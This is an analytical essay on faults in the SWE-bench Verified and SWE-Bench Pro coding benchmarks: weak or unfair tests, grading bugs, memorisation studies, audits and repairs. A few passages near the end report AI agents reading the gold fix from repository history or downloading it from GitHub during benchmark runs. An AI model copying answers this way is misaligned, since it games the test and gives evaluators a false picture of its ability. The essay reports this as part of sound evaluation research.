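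Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the grading script, which reads test results from a text log. When a log entry ran over two lines, the script sometimes mistook the test's description for its name. In one Django task, it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362", which does not exist. After correcting such errors, they found 79 more patches that should have failed, for a total of 169, with a small overlap between these and the ones found earlier.

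*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate. The team used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests never ran. GPT-5 also wrote subtly incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches submitted by the 30 best agents. At least one previously accepted patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks, whereas the earlier study found 26 weak tasks. The average score fell by 14.6 points.

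Some of these rejections may be unfair, because a test written with knowledge of the developers' fix can require details missing from the issue. The researchers inspected the new tests and found this fault in 53 tasks, which they repaired. If they had left those tasks unchanged, the stronger tests would have rejected 15.2% of the patches.

The main example seems debatable to me. One Django task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches do not. The original test uses the password `secret`, which is already text, so it cannot detect the difference. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number. Handling that case is sensible, but an annotator could reasonably say that it wasn't part of the request.

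The true share of wrong patches is probably between the cautious estimate of 11% and the 20% found with the strongest tests, at least for agents from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

### How the faults change the score

Narrow and wide tests lower the score, and weak tests raise it. Both effects can be large for the same set of patches. The agent TRAE, running on ByteDance's model Doubao-Seed-Code, officially resolved 394 tasks, or 78.8%. Its score falls to 62.2% with the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* and rises to 87.8% with Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests. If both sets of corrections were right and did not affect each other, the agent would score about 71%.

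The errors therefore partly cancel out, but not equally for every agent. TRAE drops from first to fifth place with the stronger tests, and rises from third to first with the looser tests in Aggarwal and Hu's slightly later ranking. A lead of one or two points is weak evidence that an agent writes more correct patches.

As scores approach 100%, the errors from unfair tests and weak tests are less able to cancel out. Unfair tests can have lowered a 97% score by at most three points, whereas weak tests could have raised it by considerably more. By September 2026, faulty tests were therefore more likely to inflate the best models' scores than to lower them.

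### Why did three annotators miss so much?

Why the filtering missed weak tests is the easiest to explain, because OpenAI's form did not ask annotators to look for them. Even an annotator who followed the instructions carefully could approve a test that checked almost nothing.

Under its rating scale, OpenAI also deliberately kept tasks whose tests might fail a few unusual solutions. Annotators may therefore have noticed some of the faults that later reviewers counted, but considered them minor.

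Annotators also sometimes used information that the agent would not have. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reviewed OpenAI's labels and removed 34 descriptions that all three annotators had accepted. It removed them mainly because essential information was available only through an external link, which OpenAI had told annotators to ignore.

Knowing the developers' solution may also have made faults harder to notice, although the evidence from AI judges is mixed. In *SWE-rebench V2*, a judge that saw the solution and tests caught fewer bad descriptions. But Aggarwal and Hu's judges caught 87% of the known faults in a development set when their instructions included the developers' fix and 81% when they didn't, a difference small enough to be noise. These judges also had to list everything the tests required and, for each point the issue left open, describe a correct fix that would fail the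 tests. OpenAI's annotators had to justify an overall rating, but did not have to work through the requirements one by one.

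## How much of the rise comes from models having seen the answers?

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and judged 82 of its tasks close to impossible, which implied a maximum score of 83.6%. By September 2026, 16 models from eight developers had scored higher in Vals AI's tests, and Claude Opus 5 had solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks.

The rise surprised people who had expected scores to level off. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter described a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into the length of task a model can handle. The commenter had never published it because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100%, and they had not been sure a score of 93.9% was possible.

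The models may have remembered the developers' fixes or guessed the unstated requirements. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call a task impossible, or someone may have repaired the faulty tasks since. Models have certainly seen some of the answers, but the experiments that come closest to measuring the effect suggest that this adds roughly 5 to 15 points, while the top score has risen by 64.

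### Were the 82 tasks ever impossible?

OpenAI reported along with the audit that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. GPT-5.2's published score was 80%, which means it failed about 100 of the 500 tasks. If the 31 tasks are among the 82 in which the audit found serious faults, the model failed 51 of those 82 and about 49 of the other 418. About half of its failures would then be on tasks in which the audit found no serious fault.

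A model that was better at programming could have gained a lot from those 49 tasks alone. If it solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI had not faulted, and no more of the 82 faulted tasks than GPT-5.2 did, it would score 89.8%. The last seven points of Opus 5's score are puzzling because they required solving at least 36 more of the faulted tasks.

The 82 may also include tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs. Those tasks must be solvable, but OpenAI has not published how many there are.

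Repairs to the benchmark explain very little of the rise. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's developers have fixed many faulty environments over time. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists some tasks that needed repair, including an Astropy task whose gold patch fails its own tests, a Matplotlib task with an unreliable test, and a Django task with missing template paths. But 75 of OpenAI's 82 tasks have narrow or wide tests, and an agent still can't learn the name of an unmentioned function from a repaired environment. Even if the other seven had all been environment faults that were later fixed, the ceiling would have risen only to 85%.

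Good guesses probably explain more of the rise than models having seen the answers, since a stronger model may be better at working out how a project names things. Opus 5 must have passed at least 34 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests.

It must also have passed at least 11 of the 26 tasks with wide tests, which is harder to explain because those tests require work that nobody requested. A tendency to do too much could help here, though many users would find it annoying. Anthropic notes in its card for Opus 5 that the model, at high effort settings, often makes more changes than the task requires on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark. An agent that goes on to improve the rest of SymPy's `nthroot_mod` might pass SWE-bench Verified's tests for two issues it never saw.

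Luck alone can't explain Opus 5's results, though. The model averaged 96.0% over five runs in Anthropic's own tests, so it passed at least three-quarters of the 82 tasks in an average run. A model that does this either reliably infers the developers' choices or has already seen them.

### What do the models remember?

OpenAI's best example of a model having prior knowledge of a task is django-14725. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which prevents a group of web forms from creating new records. The issue doesn't explicitly ask for a parameter of that name, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter existed, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew the release notes.

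GPT-5.2 could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, just as a programmer might from using a recent version of Django. But the agent is supposed to work on the code as it was before the change, without information about what the developers later decided. This kind of contamination is very hard to avoid, because every SWE-bench task asks for a change that the project later adopted. A model that has learned the current version of Django has learned part of the answer to many of the Django tasks.

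To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

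All three models reproduced details of some gold patches or descriptions, so their training data must have included at least some of the tasks. Whether this helped them pass is less clear, even in the published examples:

- GPT-5.2 received the number of a Django task and part of its title, which says that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It answered with the developers' condition, `if username is None or password is None`, although the hint did not mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the line in the wrong place. The developers' check comes after the function has looked for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's check comes before, so it could reject valid users, and the patch might well have failed the PASS_TO_PASS tests.
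- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of Astropy code beneath it. The developers' fix was to delete those lines, so they are still in the repository that the agent receives. GPT-5's question had also revealed that the issue was about stopping an automatic conversion, which is what the lines did.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number and reproduced a Django fix that replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of a text pattern. But the issue description, as Gemini recited it, already proposes that change.

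OpenAI did not publish how many tasks showed strong contamination, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a count for a different set of models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each issue a piece at a time, without showing the model the repository, and had people judge whether its answers contained details that could not have come from the prompt. Every model they tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%, or at least 90 tasks. The 18% figure is much stronger evidence of memory, because the 65% includes cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project could often work out.

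Still, asking a model to recall a fix is a poor way to measure how much it relies on memory in a benchmark run. A model may recite a fix that it could easily have written anyway, or use something it learned, like the name `edit_only`, without being able to recite the patch. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, but it published no comparison of success rates.

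Some agents found the later fix in the repository's stored history, so they did not need to remember it. Evaluators such as Epoch AI now remove that history before a run.

### Better memory did not always mean a better score

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and an issue description, with no access to the repository, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. The researchers then repeated the test with tasks the models were less likely to have seen. The last column averages the results in the paper's chart.

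| Source of the issues | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 71% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 56% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 56% | 50% |

About a quarter of the descriptions in each group reveal the file. When Liang and colleagues excluded those tasks, the pattern remained: o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 50% on the newer issues.

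Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased towards the 12 SWE-bench projects. The chart supports memorisation better than it supports bias towards the projects. On average, the models did no better on new issues from the familiar projects than on issues from other projects. Nearly all of the drop was between old and new issues within the same projects.

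The models may have seen the old issues alongside their fixes, but the drop has other possible explanations. Projects add and move files, and a model can't name a file that didn't exist when its training data was collected. Models do slightly better on SWE-bench Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench, but this could also be because the human filtering favoured clear descriptions and small fixes.

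In another experiment, Liang and colleagues showed models only the lines of code just before a change and asked them to continue. A task counted as memorised if the model reproduced at least one block of the developers' changes exactly. The results look quite different from the same models' benchmark scores:

| Model | Tasks with an exact match | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 18.2% | 33.2% |
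| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% | 72.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced fewer fixes than GPT-4o but scored almost twice as high. Opus 4 reproduced fixes on 10 percentage points more tasks than Sonnet 4, but their scores were the same. Liang and colleagues did not run this experiment on new tasks, so some of the matches may just be predictable code. Even so, models seem to have seen many of the answers by 2024, when they still failed most of the benchmark. Contamination may therefore have raised the early scores as well as the late ones. If it did, it explains less of the rise than of the scores themselves.

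### What happens when the code looks unfamiliar?

Chen and colleagues tested the effect on scores more directly by disguising the repositories. Their software renames a project's files, classes and functions in everything the agent sees, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It translates the names back before running the agent's commands. They also reworded the issues, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code around each bug without fixing it. They checked that the altered code still passed the PASS_TO_PASS tests and still failed the FAIL_TO_PASS tests.

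| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The largest drop, Gemini's, is probably bigger than it would be on the whole benchmark, because Chen and colleagues ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6 to 7 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by at most 2. The scores apparently depended much more on how the code looked than on how the bug reports were worded.

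A disguise could also make any task harder, whether or not a model has seen it before. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly collects new GitHub issues. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise.

GPT-5.4 mini solved only 19 of the new tasks, with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced its successes by about a quarter. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small. The number of actions the model took is more convincing evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, which suggests that the model normally finds its way around the old repositories partly from memory.

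Names also give clues that don't depend on memory. Most programmers would look for a username rule in a file called `validators.py`. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen2.5-14B picked the faulty file from a list of candidates in 62% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, but in only 42% when the researchers replaced the displayed file paths. Some of that drop must come from the less helpful names. The same may be true of Chen and colleagues' experiment, since "ledger suite" is a misleading description of a set of database queries.

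The best agents would probably lose less than these models did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini started about 25 points below their Vals AI scores with the same scaffold, so Chen and colleagues may have run them at a much lower effort setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash explored the code the most and lost the fewest points. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to navigate the disguised code, then submitted the same patch.

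*BenchChecker* (2026) also found a smaller effect for newer models. Removing contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified changed scores by 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for models from 2025. These must be relative changes, since the 2023 models scored too low to lose 42 percentage points. The paper interprets the trend as a sign that models are getting better at solving problems they have not seen. That may be right, but the difference would shrink somewhat anyway, because a model that solves nearly every task will score about the same on any subset of them, whether or not it had seen the answers.

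### Anthropic's memorisation screen

The same weakness affects Anthropic's defence of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card has a section on whether memorisation explains the model's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges some signs of memorisation. In one task, the model built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced the patch's exact helper functions.

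To find such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the patch was memorised. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or distinctive comments with the same wording. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also searched for copied comments. If either method flagged even one attempt by any model, Anthropic treated the whole task as suspect.

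Anthropic then removed the suspect tasks and recalculated the scores, using the full range of probability cut-offs because any single one would be arbitrary. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of the older models throughout, apart from some noise when fewer than about 30 tasks were left. At a cut-off of 0.7, the screen removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of the three SWE-bench versions it checked, and the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

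These figures give a rough upper limit on how much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 could come from memorisation. Mythos Preview solved about 66 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a lead of 13.1 points. Suppose the screen removed 75 tasks (15%) and the lead fell by the full 3.5 points, to 9.6. Mythos Preview would then have solved about 41 more of the remaining 425 tasks than Opus 4.6, and the other 25 extra successes, worth five points, would be on suspect tasks. If the screen caught every memorised solution, memorisation can therefore account for at most five of the 13 points, and probably fewer, since Mythos Preview may have solved some of the suspect tasks without memorised answers.

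The screen could easily have missed some, though, because it looks for copied text, and a model can use memorized information without copying anything. If Mythos Preview had memorized that Django would later have an `edit_only` parameter, it could have written its own code for it, and the auditor would have had little reason to flag it. This is the kind of information that helps a model pass narrow and wide tests.

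Removing tasks also barely changes the model's own score. If Mythos Preview had memorised 75 tasks and passed them all, it would still score 92.8% on the other 425. Counting those 75 passes as failures would lower its score on all 500 to 78.9%. Its score without memorisation depends on how many of the 75 it could have solved unaided, which the screen can't determine. Anthropic also notes that the older models' scores fell as it put suspect tasks back, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. It accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder suspect tasks, which the older models could not solve.

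Anthropic has better evidence from outside the benchmark. It reports similar gains on internal coding tests that are not in any training data. Mythos Preview also scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended. It tests mathematical proofs rather than bug fixes, but memorising more of GitHub would not explain such a large improvement.

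Anthropic's cards for later models add almost nothing on this subject. Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, and referred readers to the earlier Mythos Preview card for its memorisation screening. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic mentions no screen in the SWE-bench section and leaves SWE-bench Verified out of the summary table.

### How do the models do on new tasks?

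Tests can avoid contamination by using issues newer than the model, and such tests usually produce much lower scores. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a regularly updated collection of recent issues. The best combination of agent and model resolved 19.25% of the new tasks, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified.

A lack of human review could explain a gap of that size, even if models hadn't memorized any answers. SWE-bench-Live's tasks come from an automated process, without the kind of review that doubled GPT-4o's score on an earlier set of tasks while the projects and years stayed the same.

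SWE-rebench has results for some of the leading models of early 2026. AI-Radar reported scores from the benchmark's January edition, which had 48 new tasks. AI Productivity reported scores from the February edition, which used issues filed between 2 January and 1 March in 46 repositories. The table compares these scores with Vals AI's results for SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, February |
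|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort on SWE-rebench) | 75.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 39.6% | |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 43.8% | |

Scores on the two editions differ about as much as scores on the February edition and SWE-bench Verified do. Opus 4.6 scored 14 points higher on the February edition than on the one a month earlier, and GLM-5 scored 21 points higher, though neither model had changed. The February edition had dropped a limit of 80 steps per task, and its issues may have been easier. Since scores on new tasks can vary this much, a lower score on them doesn't measure how much a model remembered of the old ones.

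Comparing models with one another on the same new tasks avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 is slightly behind Opus 4.6 in all three columns, so neither seems to have benefited much more from memory than the other. MiniMax M2.5 is four points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 12 points behind on the January tasks. It also scores below Kimi K2 Thinking on the January tasks, despite beating it by 14 points on SWE-bench Verified. One would expect this from a model whose training had favoured SWE-bench's projects or tasks. However, there are only 48 January tasks, so the four-point gap between MiniMax and Kimi amounts to about two tasks.

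All five models came out before the top score rose from 81% to 94%, so these comparisons can't show whether memorization contributed to that increase.

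## Why did OpenAI withdraw its support for the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro?

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. It had recommended the benchmark less than five months earlier as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it was giving up. Two smaller audits had already found the same kinds of faults, and the benchmark's makers have since repaired or removed two-thirds of the public tasks.

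### How Scale AI built it

Scale AI, a company that evaluates models for the labs that make them, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) criticizes SWE-bench Verified because 161 of its 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Every SWE-Bench Pro task needs a change of at least ten lines, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each repository supplies roughly 50 to 100 of them, so no project dominates as Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

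The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone can download it |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale AI keeps it private, to check later for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories bought from startups | Scale AI publishes scores but not the code |

Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination by taking open-source code only from projects with "copyleft" licences such as the GPL. Anyone who distributes software built on such code must release their own source code on the same terms, so companies have a legal reason not to train on it. They still could, since the code is on GitHub, but the choice of licences seems to have helped. In February 2026, OpenAI tried to get models to reproduce memorised answers to SWE-Bench Pro, as it had with SWE-bench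 Verified. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

Scores on the private code are lower. Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's results page, treats the drop as a sign that unseen code gives a more realistic measure. The drop could also mean that the startups' code is harder to work with.

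### Requirements instead of rejections

OpenAI's annotators had thrown out vague tasks, but Scale AI's experts rewrote theirs, which saved larger changes that a strict filter would have removed. Scale AI collected pairs of consecutive commits rather than issues, so the experts often had little to start from. One commit message reads only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The experts turned it into a full bug report, with steps to reproduce the problem and a description of what should happen.

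They then added up to two more parts to each task. A list of requirements describes behaviour that the tests check, such as the exact wording of an error message. An "interface" section gives the name, location and inputs of any new function that the tests call. Such a section would have made the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified fair by specifying the function name `get_annotation`.

Deng and colleagues print one task in full, in which the agent must add Google Books as a back-up source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue. According to the requirements, a list named `STAGED_SOURCES` must include `google_books`, and the program must log a warning and skip a book if Google returns more than one match. The interface section names eight functions, methods and classes. Snorkel AI, which makes a rival benchmark called *Senior SWE-Bench*, uses the same task as an example of over-specified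 instructions. It counts 6,008 characters and about 39 names of functions, files and other pieces of code.

Deng and colleagues removed the additions to test their effect. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They conclude that without the additions the tests reject many valid solutions. This must explain much of the drop, because they also say that an agent should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone. But the requirements also tell the agent how the developers organised the change, which would help even if the tests were perfect, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

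Human reviewers also checked the tests and dropped any that were unrelated to the task or too broad. They relied on the requirements to make narrow tests fair. Like OpenAI's annotators in 2024, they did not look for tests that check too little.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI noted in its audit that the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that increase came from looser limits on turns and spending. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 23.3% in runs that Scale AI stopped after 50 turns or $2 of spending. In October 2025, Scale AI published new results with up to 250 turns and no spending limit, and GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 25.9% to 41.8%.

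| Model | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | Scale AI, with tight limits |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | Scale AI, with tight limits |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | Scale AI, looser limits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | Scale AI, looser limits |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | Anthropic |
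| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic |

The developers reported the last four figures themselves, and R&D World (2026) collected them. Measured from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise is 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast for tasks of this size.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro depend on the scaffold, as they do on SWE-bench Verified. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran several models with a plain command line. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the command line and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the command line, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic reported.

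### Two early audits

One critic responded to OpenAI's recommendation the next day with a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The critic found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, for example, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. The critic also found requirements that went well beyond what the tests needed and needlessly revealed details of the gold patch.

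The worst case comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task includes an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. In the developers' first version, a bug made the operator do the opposite, and SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from that version. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test passes only if the operator returns false. An agent that follows the instructions correctly will fail. The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old test.

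In May 2026 the startup Datacurve estimated how often the benchmark's grading was wrong. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for about 900 attempts. An AI judge then decided independently whether each patch solved the problem. By the judge's assessment, the benchmark's tests had rejected a correct patch in 24% of cases and accepted a wrong one in 8.5%.

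VentureBeat also reports an overall error rate of 32%, so the 24% and 8.5% must be shares of all attempts. If they were shares of correct and wrong patches respectively, the overall rate would lie between them. SWE-Bench Pro therefore rejected these models' correct patches more often than it accepted their wrong ones, and correcting both kinds of error would raise their average score on this sample by about 15 points.

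The estimate is less precise than 900 attempts would suggest, because the attempts cover only 30 tasks. One unfair test can produce 30 wrong verdicts, or 3.3% of the total, so seven or eight such tests could account for the whole 24%. Humans also did not routinely check the judge's verdicts.

Datacurve also had something to gain, since it published the audit together with its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, whose tests it found wrong in only 1.4% of cases. *TestJack* (2026) later judged the instructions underspecified in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, which makes it harder to say which passing patches are correct. This doesn't directly contradict Datacurve's low error rate. In the two cases *TestJack* examines closely, every attempt had passed the official tests, and the doubt was over what the instructions meant. Datacurve released its data and the agents' full runs, so others can check its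 work.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI first used an automatic filter to check each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex investigated each task. They could open the repository, run the tests and study the failed attempts, which helped them tell whether missing details could be inferred from nearby code. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

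In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They had to form their own opinion from the instructions, tests and gold patch before looking at the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's "about 30%" is roughly the midpoint of the two results.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: overly strict tests, underspecified instructions, tests that check too little, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of the tasks with misleading instructions, again from Open Library. The instructions ask for a single space where the hidden test requires two. The error was in the requirements that someone had written to make the task fair.

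The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure compares the kinds of fault they identified, not whether they judged a task broken, though The Decoder presents it as how often the two sides agreed. The engineers also tended to give a task several labels where the agents gave one. The widest gap was over tests that check too little. That was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents' for 4.1% (about 30). One likely reason is that the automatic analysis drew heavily on failed attempts. A weak test produces no failure to investigate, so someone has to notice what it leaves out.

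Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges checked all 731 tasks, but only for overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu report that the judges flagged 258 tasks (35%), compared with 23% on SWE-bench Verified, and rated 45% of the flagged tasks as severe, compared with 33%. So the written requirements had not solved the problem they were meant to solve, though larger code changes probably also give tests more details to be strict about.

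The judges may have missed some cases. They caught 97% of the known cases from the original SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions are so long that it is easy to assume a detail is mentioned somewhere in them.

### Did OpenAI have other reasons?

OpenAI trailed Anthropic on SWE-Bench Pro when it withdrew its support, which gave it an obvious interest in discrediting the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, while three of Anthropic's models scored between 77% and 81%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, a day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

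The finding still holds up, because Datacurve had reached a similar conclusion before OpenAI, and Aggarwal and Hu did so afterwards with a different method. OpenAI's stated reason is that it relies on these scores for safety decisions, which is also the reason it gave in 2024.

OpenAI didn't name a successor this time. It asked for new benchmarks whose tasks experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

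### How can a model score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, but the highest possible score would be 70% if all the broken tasks were impossible. So it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

Weak tests can explain some of those passes, because a test that checks too little makes a task easier. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, about 69 of them mainly for weak tests. The other 180 could block a correct solution, which would limit scores to 75%. The agents' figures give a limit of 77%. Mythos 5 resolved about 587 tasks, 26 to 36 more than these limits allow. Either its solutions met the requirements of some strict tests through guesswork or prior knowledge, or OpenAI's reviewers were wrong about those tests.

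Some models have also copied the answers. The original containers included each project's later history, and Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the fix there in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for this reason, according to The Decoder. Other models could download the fix from GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) describes a leading model that copied the published solution on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it could solve only 237 of them.

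This may have affected Anthropic's 80.3%, depending on how the company ran the test. The Center for AI Safety tested Claude Opus 4.6 with the history hidden and GitHub blocked, and still got a higher score than Anthropic did, so Anthropic's published figure for that model, at least, doesn't seem to be due to copying.

### Scale AI repairs the benchmark

Before the audits, Scale AI had made only small repairs. In February 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's recommendation, Scale AI used the benchmark's code page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, to announce the removal of some outdated tests, including ones that passed only in 2025.

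Its full answer came in October 2026 with SWE-Bench Pro V2, made together with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which leaves 642. They count each task once, under its main fault:

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
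| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading script or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But nearly half of them had problems with the grading scripts, many of which ran a project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted. The problems in the first four rows are closer to what OpenAI was looking for, and they affect 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. Some of those repairs only added a short clarification, so the match with OpenAI's 30% is partly a coincidence.

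In the last round of checks before the final review, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, and an AI judge studied failed attempts to decide whether the model or the task was at fault. Together they flagged 200 tasks. In one, from the security scanner vuls, two agents attempting it followed the instructions and reported an application as "Sample.app". The test requires "Sample" because the gold patch removes the ".app" ending, a step missing from the instructions.

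Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often claims that the instructions gave away the solution. In OpenAI's audit, by contrast, humans had found more faults than the agents. The results probably differ because OpenAI's agents had already discarded many doubtful cases before the count, while Scale AI's engineers received the raw flags.

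The engineers never changed a test to fit the instructions. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions left out, they added that behaviour to the instructions. If the test depended on how the developers had written their code, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. They also didn't write new tests where the existing ones were weak, so 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests were removed. In one of them, from flipt, a function for reading saved data could return "false" every time and still pass.

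For each revised instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. Scale AI kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than the one behind SWE-bench Verified, where annotators saw the developers' fix first and wrote no code. But it tests only one engineer's reading of the instruction, and a solution based on another sensible reading might still fail.

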